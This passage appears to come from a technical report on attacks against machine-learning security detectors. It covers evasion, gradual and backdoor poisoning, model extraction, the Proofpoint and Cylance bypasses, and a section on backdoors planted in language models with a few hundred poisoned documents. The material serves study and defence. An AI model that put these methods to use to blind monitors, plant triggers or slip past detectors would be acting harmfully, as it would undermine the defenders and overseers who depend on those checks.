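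A rule with one feature can illustrate these side effects. Suppose the rule flags any flow whose average packet size is below 100 bytes, and an attack sends twenty packets of 80 bytes. The attacker could evade the rule by adding five packets of 200 bytes or by padding each original packet to 100 bytes.

| Feature | Original attack | Five packets added | Every packet padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average packet size | 80 bytes | 104 bytes | 100 bytes |
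| Packets sent | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Bytes sent | 1,600 | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Standard deviation of packet size | 0 | 48 bytes | 0 |

Both versions get past the rule. But the added packets increase the byte count by 63% and make the packet sizes much more varied, so a detector that uses those features might still flag the flow. If the attacker also wants to keep the original packet rate, the flow has to last 25% longer.

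Some changes are impossible or self-defeating. elShehaby and Matrawy give the example of trying to increase a yes-or-no feature that is already at its maximum of 1. A false length in a packet's header makes the receiving machine discard the packet. Changing the contents may disable the attack, for example by altering the database command that was supposed to do the damage.

The invoice thief has to move three gigabytes, whatever the packets look like. Splitting the transfer into ten flows of 300 megabytes would make each flow look more ordinary, but the daily total for the outside server would still be three gigabytes.

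### Why evasion may be impractical

In the March 2026 version of their paper, elShehaby and Matrawy support their argument with an attack tree, a diagram that starts with the attacker's goal and branches into what the attacker would need to reach it. One main branch covers feature-space attacks. These require access to the feature list inside the IDS, and an attacker who already controls the IDS has simpler ways to avoid detection.

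In a traffic-space attack, the attacker alters the traffic itself. The attacker must keep the traffic valid and the attack working, deal with the side effects of the changes, and find out which features the detector uses and how it responds to them. elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that attackers can usually meet all these conditions. They also note that researchers who publish such attacks rarely check whether the altered traffic still does harm.

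They find three routes somewhat feasible, and give a published example of each:

- **Blind changes.** Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets from infected machines. This needs no knowledge of the detector and no feedback from it. However, the change may have no effect or make the attack easier to detect, and the attacker won't know which.
- **Side channels.** Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) inferred a detector's behaviour from response times, processor use and dropped packets. These signals also vary with the load on the network, and collecting them takes a long time, during which someone may notice the attacker.
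- **A substitute model.** In *Adv-Bot*, Debicha, Cochez and colleagues (2023) trained their own detector and altered the traffic of a botnet, a group of infected machines under one attacker's control, until it fooled that detector. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the attack assumes access to half of the target's training data, which an outsider is very unlikely to have.

elShehaby and Matrawy still think that these attacks could do serious damage. Their claim is that each has at least one practical obstacle, and that much of the research gives the attacker too much help.

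### How retraining affects an attack

A model that changes every day is also harder to evade, because the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with three detectors: a plain neural network; a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring inputs; and a support vector machine, which here separated the two classes with a flat boundary. They first removed extreme values from their data, which came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the simulated dataset in which other researchers had found errors.

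elShehaby and Matrawy retrained each detector daily for three days, on a random sample of data from that day and all the earlier ones. Their simulated attacker knew everything about the first day's model and could edit the features directly. They used this knowledge to attack that model, then the models from one and two days later. They deliberately chose a very strong attacker and very simple retraining to see whether even basic retraining would help.

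The table shows each detector's recall under PGD.

| Detector | No attack | Knowledge up to date | Knowledge one day old | Knowledge two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining helped all three detectors, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. But the neural network still missed 14% of the altered attacks on the last day, more than on the day before.

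elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise accuracy, which makes the original attacks look more successful at evasion than they were. They altered the benign flows as well as the malicious ones, so part of the fall in accuracy came from false alarms. Under FGSM, for example, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 84.2%, but it still caught 99.5% of the malicious flows. An attacker trying to hide would gain almost nothing from that.

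Three days of simulated traffic are also too little to show how well retraining works in general. The dataset's creators ran different attacks on different days, so the models may have changed more overnight than they would on a network with steadier traffic. The experiment also did not test an attacker who used a new substitute model each day, whose attacks might lose less of their effectiveness. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, which do not depend on the gradient.

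### Attackers with less knowledge

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) agree with much of this criticism. They describe an attacker by five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to change either traffic or features. Their survey of research up to March 2021 lists 39 attack scenarios. Eighteen assume full knowledge of the trained model, and only five involve changes to traffic.

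Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who already controls a machine on the network and can change its traffic. This attacker can guess some of the features the detector uses, since most detectors use similar ones, but gets no feedback from the detector and has no access to its training data. They think someone of average skill could carry out such an attack with few resources.

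An attacker who knows only some of the features a detector uses may still evade it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Aiken and Scott-Hayward, with such partial knowledge, changed the contents of packets and reduced detection from 99.9% to 70%. If an attacker could do the same to all 1,000 malicious flows on the example company's network each day, the detector would miss 300 instead of one.

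Attackers can evade a detector more easily when they get more feedback from it. In another 2019 experiment, by Wu and colleagues, a program learned by trial and error to add useless data to a botnet's packets. It saw the detector's verdict on each attempt and evaded detection almost 80% of the time after only dozens of attempts. An attacker could get this feedback by buying a copy of the detector or by watching how an automated response tool reacts. But the attacker has to know which product to buy and how the company has set it up, and each test on the live network may raise an alert.

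Evading detection on most flows may not be enough to hide an intrusion. If an attack needs 20 flows and each has an 80% chance of evading detection, the chance that all 20 do is about 1%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which overstates the defender's chances of catching the attack, because a change that hides one flow will often hide others like it.

More recent attacks are designed to work without feedback or stolen data. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) assumes an outsider who uses public information to build an imitation of the target network, records its traffic and trains a substitute detector. The outsider can then change the length of a flow and the number of packets and bytes sent. The paper reports successful evasion of detectors on networks of connected devices, such as smart-home equipment.

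This partly answers the objection to *Adv-Bot*, because the attacker no longer needs the target's training data. It works only if the imitation is close enough, which is plausible for a smart home with devices that anyone can buy, but much harder for an office with 2,000 workstations and its own patterns of use.

The two sides therefore agree that it is unrealistic to expect an attacker to know everything about a detector. They disagree about how much an attacker can achieve with guesses and an imitation of the detector, and the answer probably depends on how ordinary the target network is.

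### What attackers have done in practice

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), by university and industry researchers, found no real attacker who used gradients to build an attack. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, it argues that attackers evade models by simpler methods that also work. This supports spending money on the weaknesses those methods exploit before weaknesses that take gradients to exploit.

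The finding is weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients, because an attacker could calculate them privately and the defender would see only some oddly sized packets. It also describes attackers in 2023, when this kind of work needed scarce expertise. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so some of that expertise may now be easier to obtain.

A commercial detector can be vulnerable when attackers can test it freely. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how researchers attacked the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser. The researchers could not read its code, but they could visit as many of their own web pages as they liked and see which ones triggered a warning. They worked out which features mattered and disguised a phishing page so that the detector's score for it fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A network detector normally runs on a protected machine, which makes this kind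 of testing much harder.

### Accurate models can be fragile

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* tested whether the most accurate detector is also the hardest to fool. It compared the random forest that scored 99.98% with two neural networks. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences. The researchers call the other a convolutional network but describe it as six fully connected layers, so it appears in the table as a deep network.

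| Detector | Accuracy with no attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Deep network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |

The most accurate model, a forest of decision trees, failed almost completely after the smallest change, even though the researchers had calculated that change to fool the deep network. They attribute the failure to the forest's sharp cut-off points, since a tiny change can push a flow across one. They recommend convolutional networks for detectors that may face this kind of attack.

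Another possible explanation is the choice of features. The models' inputs included each flow's time and identifier, which can act as shortcuts when an attack takes place at a particular time. If the recorded times had a standard deviation of one day, an ε of 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes, perhaps far enough to take it outside the period of the attack. The forest's drop in performance would then have little to do with evasion on a live network, where every flow has a new time.

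Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, reached a different ranking with 15 detectors and eight attacks. The attacks were again in feature space. Alatawi calculated them on one neural network, which did very badly, as one would expect, and then tried them on the other models. Decision trees are not always fragile, since Alatawi's recall figures imply that the random forest missed about 70% of the altered flows but LightGBM, which also uses decision trees, missed only about 25%.

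LightGBM's scores imply that it flagged about 6% of benign flows before any attack, compared with less than 1% for the random forest. A detector that flags more of everything will also catch more altered attacks, so a fair comparison would first set every detector to the same false-positive rate. On the example company's network, a 6% false-positive rate would mean about 600,000 false alarms a day.

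Both studies support the narrower conclusion that a detector's accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack. Neither shows which type of model a SOC should buy.

### Adversarial training and ensembles

In adversarial training, the defender creates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. The model then learns to recognise attacks altered in similar ways. Creating the examples means training takes more time and computing power, and the model may become less accurate on ordinary traffic.

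An ensemble combines the classifications of several models, in the hope that an attack that evades one will not evade the others. Alatawi tested both defences separately and then together. The table shows the share of altered attacks that the detectors labelled benign, averaged over the eight attacks.

| Defence | Altered attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None, average of 15 detectors | 56% |
| Ensemble, majority vote | 60% |
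| Ensemble, average of the models' scores | 55% |
| Ensemble, another model combines the verdicts | 52% |
| Adversarial training, average of the detectors | 25% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 3% |

(Alatawi's abstract gives 41% for the detectors with no defence, but the detailed results support 56%.)

Ensembles by themselves barely helped, and did worse than LightGBM alone. Their members shared a weakness, so the PGD attack evaded the ensembles up to 98% of the time. Adversarial training reduced PGD's success rate to 5%, but was much less effective against some other attacks. ZOO, which estimates the gradient from repeated queries, still succeeded 44% of the time.

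The combined defence achieved excellent results on an easy test. Alatawi trained and tested it on examples from the same eight attacks, all calculated on the same neural network. A second model correctly identified the attack behind an altered flow 97% of the time. The attacks evidently left recognisable marks, and the defence may have learned those marks instead of how to resist evasion in general. Some of these marks may not occur in real traffic. For example, a feature-space attack can produce a flow with 37.4 packets, which no attacker could send.

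A stronger test would let the attacker study the finished defence and design a new attack against it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) did this for ten published methods of detecting adversarial images and defeated all ten. Alatawi did not include such an attacker and describes her results as limited to the attacks she tested. The same caution applies to Debicha and colleagues, who built a detector for traffic altered by their own attack and report that it catches most of that traffic.

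Even without an adaptive attacker, the combined defence might produce too many alerts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on each class, was 98%. A detector with that score could wrongly flag 1% of benign flows, or about 100,000 false alarms a day at the example company.

### Features that are hard to alter

A defender can also remove the features that an attacker can most easily change. elShehaby and Matrawy developed a "perturb-ability score" for this purpose, which rates how easily someone could change each feature in real traffic. This defence needs no adversarial examples. It also makes it less useful for an attacker to guess which features the model uses, because the model may no longer use the obvious ones.

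Limiting a detector to features an attacker cannot change can remove the evidence it needs. Debicha and colleagues list 13 common features. An outsider can directly change the flow's duration, the packets sent and the bytes sent. Five others, such as packets per second, change as a result. The remaining five are the protocol, the two port numbers, and the packets and bytes that come back. A detector using only these five could not tell that three gigabytes of invoices had been sent out of the network, because it would not measure the bytes sent.

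Whether a feature is hard to alter also depends on who controls the other machine. Researchers usually assume an attacker can't alter the returning traffic, because the victim's machine sends it. In the invoice case, the thief's own server sends it and could return as much data as the thief liked. The company should therefore judge how hard each feature is to alter separately for attacks coming in and for data going out.

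### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a model's classification. In the earlier example with two features, the score of 0.93 was 0.03 above the threshold. If the gradient is the same everywhere, moving both features by ε can lower the score by at most 0.8 × ε. To reach the threshold, ε must be at least 0.03 / 0.8, or 0.0375. Below that, the detector will always raise an alert, whatever method the attacker uses.

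Real models are more complicated, but some techniques still give a guarantee. Interval bound propagation follows the full range of possible inputs through a neural network to find the lowest score it could produce. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and calculates a bound from how consistently the model labels them. This bound holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and processing the copies takes time.

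*Categorical Robustness Assessment* reports what it calls certified robustness metrics, but calculates them from the average distance between flows of the same class. That average does not give a bound on how much a flow can be altered before the detector's verdict changes, because flows that are far apart can still be close to the decision boundary. The paper acknowledges that its estimates are not guarantees.

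Even a real guarantee may cover too little. If the duration feature runs from zero to two hours, a bound of 0.0375 covers changes of up to four and a half minutes, and the thief could take an extra ten. Limits on the size of a change make sense for pictures, where a person might notice the difference. But nobody looks at most flow records, so an attacker can change the traffic by any amount as long as the attack still works.

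### Independent sensors

A company can make evasion harder by collecting evidence unaffected by changes to the traffic. Changing the size or timing of the invoice transfer doesn't alter the sign-in from an unfamiliar location or the workstation's record of which program read the files.

Suppose altered traffic gets past the network detector 80% of the time, and workstation monitoring misses the theft 20% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the thief evades both only 16% of the time. A second network model that used the same flow record might add almost no protection, as happened with Alatawi's ensembles.

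The extra sensor also produces false alarms, so the company has to consider the combined number of alerts when it sets the two thresholds. An attacker who has taken over the workstation may also be able to switch off its monitoring or delete its logs, so the company should copy the logs to another machine as soon as they are written and investigate any workstation that suddenly stops sending them.

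## Corrupting what a detector learns

An attacker using evasion has to alter each attack to get past the model. Poisoning changes the model itself, so later attacks need little or no disguise. Poisoning takes more patience, but it doesn't require access to the finished model.

### Ways into the training data

An attacker can corrupt a detector through the live traffic a company uses to train it. The invoice thief could send harmless files to the outside server every night for a month before stealing anything. If the detector kept learning during that month, the server would look familiar by the time the thief sent the invoices there.

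Attackers can also corrupt training data through shared threat feeds. Vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a malware classifier, so many vendors use platforms where anyone can submit a file. The platform labels each file by running several antivirus programs on it. Severi, Meyer and colleagues point out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) that an attacker can't control those labels but can choose which files to submit.

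Analysts' labels carry a similar risk. An attacker with a foothold in the network could keep triggering the same alert with harmless activity until analysts routinely closed it. The detector would then learn from each closed case that such activity is benign. If an AI analyst closes alerts without human review, the attacker doesn't have to fool a person.

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their traffic. Each partner trains a copy on its own traffic and sends only the changes to a coordinator, who combines them. Liu and colleagues list poisoning among the challenges of this approach. The coordinator can't inspect a partner's traffic for tampering, because federated learning is meant to keep that traffic private. Poisoning can also arise inside one company if a detector's thresholds depend on events from many computers, as in the detector of unusual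 program launches in F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*.

### Blinding, over-alerting and backdoors

A blinding attack makthe detector miss attacks in general or attacks of one kind. Severi and colleagues cite an early example, the "red herring" attack on Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for worms. The attacker put a meaningless feature in early copies of a worm, so that Polygraph's signature would require it, and then left it out of later copies.

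An over-alerting attack teaches the detector that ordinary traffic is malicious. If poisoning raised the example company's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the SOC would get about 10,000 more false alarms a day. The SOC might then raise the alert threshold to cope, and the detector would miss more real attacks.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen. For example, a detector might work normally except that it labels any flow benign if the packets arrive exactly 0.37 seconds apart. Testing it on ordinary attacks would not reveal the backdoor.

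Some methods of corruption are harder for a defender to detect than others. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) rates the difficulty of detecting label flipping, which gives training examples the wrong labels, as low to moderate. It rates subtle changes that make records imitate benign traffic as hard to detect.

### A baseline that rises 4% a day

Suppose the company's software keeps a baseline, b, for the amount of data each workstation sends out in a day. If a workstation sends x today, the new baseline is 0.9b + 0.1x. An alarm sounds if x is above 1.5b. An attacker who controls the workstation can stay below the alarm by sending 1.4b every day. The new baseline is then

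0.9b + 0.1 × 1.4b = 1.04b

The baseline therefore grows by 4% a day. After n days it is 1.04ⁿ times its original value, and after 59 days it is more than ten times the original. The table starts from a baseline of 300 megabytes.

| Days of poisoning so far | Baseline | Alarm threshold | Attacker sends next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 MB | 450 MB | 420 MB |
| 10 | 444 MB | 666 MB | 622 MB |
| 30 | 973 MB | 1,460 MB | 1,362 MB |
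| 49 | 2,050 MB | 3,075 MB | 2,870 MB |
| 59 | 3,035 MB | 4,552 MB | 4,248 MB |

After 49 days, the workstation could send three gigabytes in a day without raising an alarm.

A fixed long-term reference stops this. The company could take the figure of 300 megabytes from a month that someone has checked, and add a second alarm at twice that amount. The attacker would set it off on the eleventh day. An attacker who knew about the second alarm could get no higher than just under 600 megabytes without triggering it.

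The company could instead cap how far the baseline can rise without a person's approval. With a cap of 20% above the last approved value, the baseline would stop at 360 megabytes and the alarm threshold at 540. A cap on speed alone would only delay the attacker. A baseline that could rise by at most 0.5% a day would still reach ten times its original value in 462 days. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* reaches a similar conclusion for a detector that measures distance from a moving average of past data. An unconstrained attacker can poison that detector, but suitable constraints can make the attack arbitrarily difficult.

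Both remedies also hinder legitimate growth, such as a new backup system, and neither works if staff approve every increase without checking. They don't stop slow theft either. Even if the baseline never moved, a thief could take an extra 120 megabytes a day and have all three gigabytes in 25 days. The company would need a limit on monthly totals to catch that.

### ANTIDOTE

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports the founding experiment on poisoning a network detector, which used traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find a few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic across all the links. It flagged measurements that those patterns explained badly, and retrained every week.

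The simulated attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic between two sites undetected. During the training week, the attacker added useless traffic, or "chaff", along the same route. PCA captures the largest variations in traffic, so irregular chaff led it to treat big swings on that route as normal. In one version, the attacker could see only the traffic on the local link, and added chaff when that link was already busy. Adding 10% to average traffic on the affected links in this way raised the share of floods the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

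Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slower "Boiling Frog" attack, in which the attacker added more chaff each week. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Before each retraining, the detector removed any traffic it had flagged, but at the slower growth rates this removed only about 5% of the chaff.

The Boiling Frog test used simulated traffic because the real traffic changed too much for PCA to work consistently from one week to the next. The results are therefore good evidence that gradual poisoning can work, but they don't reliably show how many weeks it would take on a real network.

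ANTIDOTE, a defence against poisoning, replaces the usual measure of variation with one based on the median. If five measurements are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and an attacker raises the last to 100, the mean rises from 12 to about 29 but the median stays at 12. The new detector resisted poisoning much better than the original, and did about as well when there was no attack. But a median helps only if most of the data is clean. If the attacker inflates every day's total, as in the example of the rising baseline, the median of recent days rises too.

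### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a malware classifier even when every training label is correct. The attacker adds a hidden pattern, or watermark, to benign programs and submits them to a threat feed. Antivirus programs correctly label them benign, and a classifier trained on the feed learns to associate the watermark with benign software. The attacker then adds the same watermark to malware so that the classifier will label it benign.

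In the main test, the researchers poisoned 6,000 of the 600,000 training files (1%) for LightGBM, the tree-based model. They used an explanation method to find the features that most influenced its classifications. When they could set any 8 of the 2,351 features, the poisoned model detected less than 3% of the watermarked malware, all of which a model trained on clean data had detected. The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary files barely changed.

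A real program can't take arbitrary feature values and still run. When the watermark used only the 17 features that the watermarking software could reliably edit, the poisoned classifier still caught 56% of the watermarked malware. In a separate check, between 61% and 66% of successfully watermarked malware still worked as intended.

They then tried to remove the poisoned files before training. The best filter was an isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows its results for two watermarks on LightGBM. The stealthier watermark used combinations of values already common in benign files.

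| Watermark | Malware caught before filtering | Poisoned files removed | Malware caught after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effective | 56% | 6,000 of 6,000 | 99% |
| Stealthier | 83% | 204 of 6,000 | 84% |

The filter failed almost completely against the stealthier watermark, but that watermark hid only 17% of the malware, so an attacker had to give up much of the benefit to avoid the filter. The filter also removed about 9,000 to 11,000 clean files, and it worked only when the researchers limited it to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

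### A backdoor in a flow detector

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report a backdoor that needs far less poisoned data. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 after altering as little as 0.001% of the data. That would be 100 flows in a training set the size of the example company's daily traffic. The network performed normally on clean data but labelled attacks benign when a chosen feature contained the trigger.

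Timing features, such as the total gap between packets, made the most effective triggers, and an attacker can alter them by delaying packets without changing their contents. Features based on packets per second generally needed more poisoned data. However, the researchers edited flow records directly. They did not show that an outsider could get suitable flows into a company's training data with the labels the attack needs. The dataset also has the faults that Engelen and colleagues found.

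Spelter and colleagues look for a backdoor by changing one feature at a time and finding the smallest change that makes most attack flows, such as 80%, look benign. This search can mislead because clean models also have features that are easy to exploit. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st. The researchers therefore repeat the search on a second model, trained on a small set of trusted data, and look for the features on which the two models differ most. With this comparison, the poisoned feature ranked first in two of three cases and second in the other.

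The defender can then remove training records that contain the suspected trigger and retrain the model. If the original data is no longer available, the defender can disable the neurons that respond to the trigger and fine-tune the model on clean data. Both remedies depend on finding the trigger, and a trigger spread over several features would be harder to find by checking each feature separately.

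### Poisoned language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the language model. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

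Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 such documents, but not when trained on 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

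The fine-tuning result is more relevant to a SOC. A company that fine-tunes its AI analyst on closed cases is training it on text that attackers wrote, such as file names and commands. Adding more clean cases may not dilute the poisoned ones. But the attacker would also have to get the right verdicts into the training data, for instance by leading analysts to close many cases containing the trigger as benign.

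Souly and colleagues did not test a backdoor that makes a model dismiss alerts. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples, and whether a backdoor from the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. The finding may not hold for random forests or Kitsune's small autoencoders, which learn differently and use a few dozen or a few hundred features.

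### Retraining and poisoning

Frequent retraining helps against drift and against evasion attacks based on an older model, but every round gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned data. If the company in the baseline example applied its formula weekly instead of daily, an attacker would need 59 weeks to raise the baseline tenfold, but the software would take seven times as long to adjust to a legitimate change.

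The company can avoid part of this conflict by retraining often but waiting before it trusts new data. The model could change every day while the long-term reference and the test data stay fixed. Changing the model may itself provide some of the protection against evasion, and the company could do this by retraining on a new random sample of older, checked traffic.

### Defences against poisoning

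*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the usual defences as validating training data, flagging unusual records and using training methods that tolerate some corruption. The experiments above mostly test these kinds of defence. The case for recording where data came from, delaying the use of new data and rolling back models rests more on reasoning about how poisoning works than on experiments.

Provenance records show where each training example came from, who or what labelled it, and which models were trained on it. If a partner or feed turns out to be compromised, the company can use these records to find the affected models and retrain them without that data, though the records don't reveal whether an example is poisoned. The company can also limit how much of the training data comes from any one source.

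Data sanitising removes suspicious records before training. It works best on poison that looks unusual, as Severi and colleagues' results show. It may also remove rare but legitimate traffic, which would then cause false alarms. In federated learning, the coordinator can only look for unusual updates, because the traffic stays with the partners.

In a held-out check, the company tests each new model on attacks and ordinary traffic kept out of the training data. This can catch a model that has stopped detecting attacks or started raising too many alerts. The company should compare the new model with a fixed early version as well as yesterday's, because a change of 4% a day is easy to miss. A model with a backdoor would usually pass this check, since the test data is unlikely to contain the trigger.

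Delayed adoption holds new data back from training so that staff can discard it if they discover an intrusion. A 30-day delay may be too short, because investigations of successful attacks at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average. A longer delay leaves the detector further behind changes in normal traffic.

Rolling back to an earlier model helps only if the company has kept one from before the poisoning began. If it discovered the rising baseline after 59 days and went back 30 days, the baseline would still be more than three times its original value. The company therefore needs to keep some much older versions and enough clean data to update them. It also has to protect the stored models, because an attacker who can replace a model file doesn't need to poison its training data.

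### Evidence from outside the laboratory

These studies are all laboratory experiments, and none documents an attacker poisoning a detector on a working company's network. They show that poisoning is possible under stated conditions, but not how often anyone tries it. The lack of field cases in these studies is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one may leave little to find. A detector poisoned to miss an attack raises no alert when it happens, and a company that discards its old training data may never know whether poisoning or an ordinary mistake caused the miss.

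## Copying the model and tampering with its software

An attacker can learn how a detector works without changing it. In a technique called model extraction, the attacker sends the detector inputs, records its answers, and trains another model to give the same answers. The attacker can then try thousands of variations of an attack on this copy offline and use only the ones that fool the copy.

Suppose a detector calculates its score as 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.3b, where a and b are two features on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker doesn't know the formula but can submit any input and read the exact score. The score is 0.1 when both features are 0, 0.7 when a is 1 and b is 0, and 0.4 when a is 0 and b is 1. The attacker can work out the whole formula from those three queries, and would need 101 for a formula of this kind with 100 features.

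Hiding the detector's score slows copying but doesn't prevent it. If the detector returned only "alert" or "no alert", with a threshold of 0.5, the attacker could keep b at 0 and look for the value of a at which the verdict changes. By halving the range with each query, the attacker could find that value to within a thousandth in ten queries.

Larger models are harder to copy. NIST cites research by Jagielski and colleagues showing that nobody can recover a model exactly from its answers, and that even building a functionally equivalent one can take a prohibitive amount of computing. But an imperfect copy is still useful to an attacker if it makes enough of the same mistakes as the original.

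### The Proofpoint email filter

Proofpoint Email Protection checks a company's email for spam and malicious messages. Versions up to September 2019 exposed their scores in email headers, the technical lines sent with each message. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter scored each word on several variables and labelled an email spam if its overall score was too low.

PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes how researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of the filter's model. They used what they learned from it to write malicious emails that got good scores from the live filter and went undetected. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, in 2019.

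The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* treats the exposed scores as a flaw in the product. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as low severity, 3.7 out of 10. That rating is reasonable for the leak alone, since a score in a header does no damage until someone uses it.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* links to two advisories from Proofpoint but doesn't describe what the company changed. The most direct remedy would be to remove the scores before outsiders can read them. An attacker with a mailbox behind the same filter could still see whether each email arrived, but would learn much less from each attempt.

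### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT is antivirus software that uses a neural network to score programs from −1000, the most malicious, to +1000, the most benign. In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to get malware past it.

Skylight's researchers could study Cylance's product directly, so they didn't have to train a copy. They read its logs, reverse-engineered its code, and consulted Cylance's patents and public talks. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reports that they found a bias towards a popular video game. Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

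The researchers copied strings from the game's main program and added them to the end of malware files. This raised the score of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, from −852 to +999. Almost 90% of the 384 malicious programs they altered evaded detection.

CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with five different programs would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent.

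BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's parent company, disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass" but made three changes. To detect tampering, it added controls to the software that extracts features from a file. It changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance distributed the patch automatically from 21 July, three days after Skylight went public, and called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center disagreed. It expected the patch to stop the particular strings Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still succeed by tampering with the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on image recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would restrict an attacker.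 Severi and colleagues' later watermarking tests suggest that the structure does restrict attackers to some extent.

Other products may have similar weaknesses. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight's Ashkenazy says the risk depends on how heavily a product relies on its AI model. The CERT Coordination Center advised customers to add another layer of detection, such as a network IDS, and developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

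### Why a network detector is harder to copy

Anyone who buys an antivirus product can test as many files on it as they like without the vendor's other customers noticing. An outsider can't do this with the example company's network detector, because its scores go only to the SOC. An outsider who watches the response tool learns only one verdict for each workstation it isolates, and copying a complex model could require more verdicts than the company has workstations.

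Buying the product a defender uses helps an attacker most when the vendor gives every customer the same trained model. It helps less with an anomaly detector that learns from each customer's traffic, because the attacker's copy would have learned from a different network.

A company can lose this advantage by exposing its detector's output, as Proofpoint's customers did through their email headers. It could also do so by showing users a score on the page explaining why a connection failed, or by letting every employee open the SOC's dashboard.

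### What models and logs reveal

A stolen detector can also reveal facts about the network it protects. A decision tree might test whether traffic is going to a particular address, which suggests the machine there is important. An anomaly detector can reveal the company's routine, because it gives low scores to familiar traffic. An attacker with a copy could feed it imitation backups for every hour of the night, and the real backup would probably run at the hour with the lowest score.

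NIST describes more general versions of these attacks. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model's error on it is unusually low. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the data as a whole, such as what share of the traffic comes from industrial equipment.

Differential privacy is the main mathematical defence against membership inference. It adds randomness to training so that including or excluding one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the attacker learns very little. Organisations often choose much larger values to keep their results accurate. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 in 2020, which allows a factor of more than 300 million, although the real protection may be much better than this worst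 case.

Differential privacy has limited value for a network detector. Its guarantee weakens when many records concern the same thing, and an important server may appear in thousands of flows. NIST also warns that it doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction, and that several studies found it ineffective against property inference.

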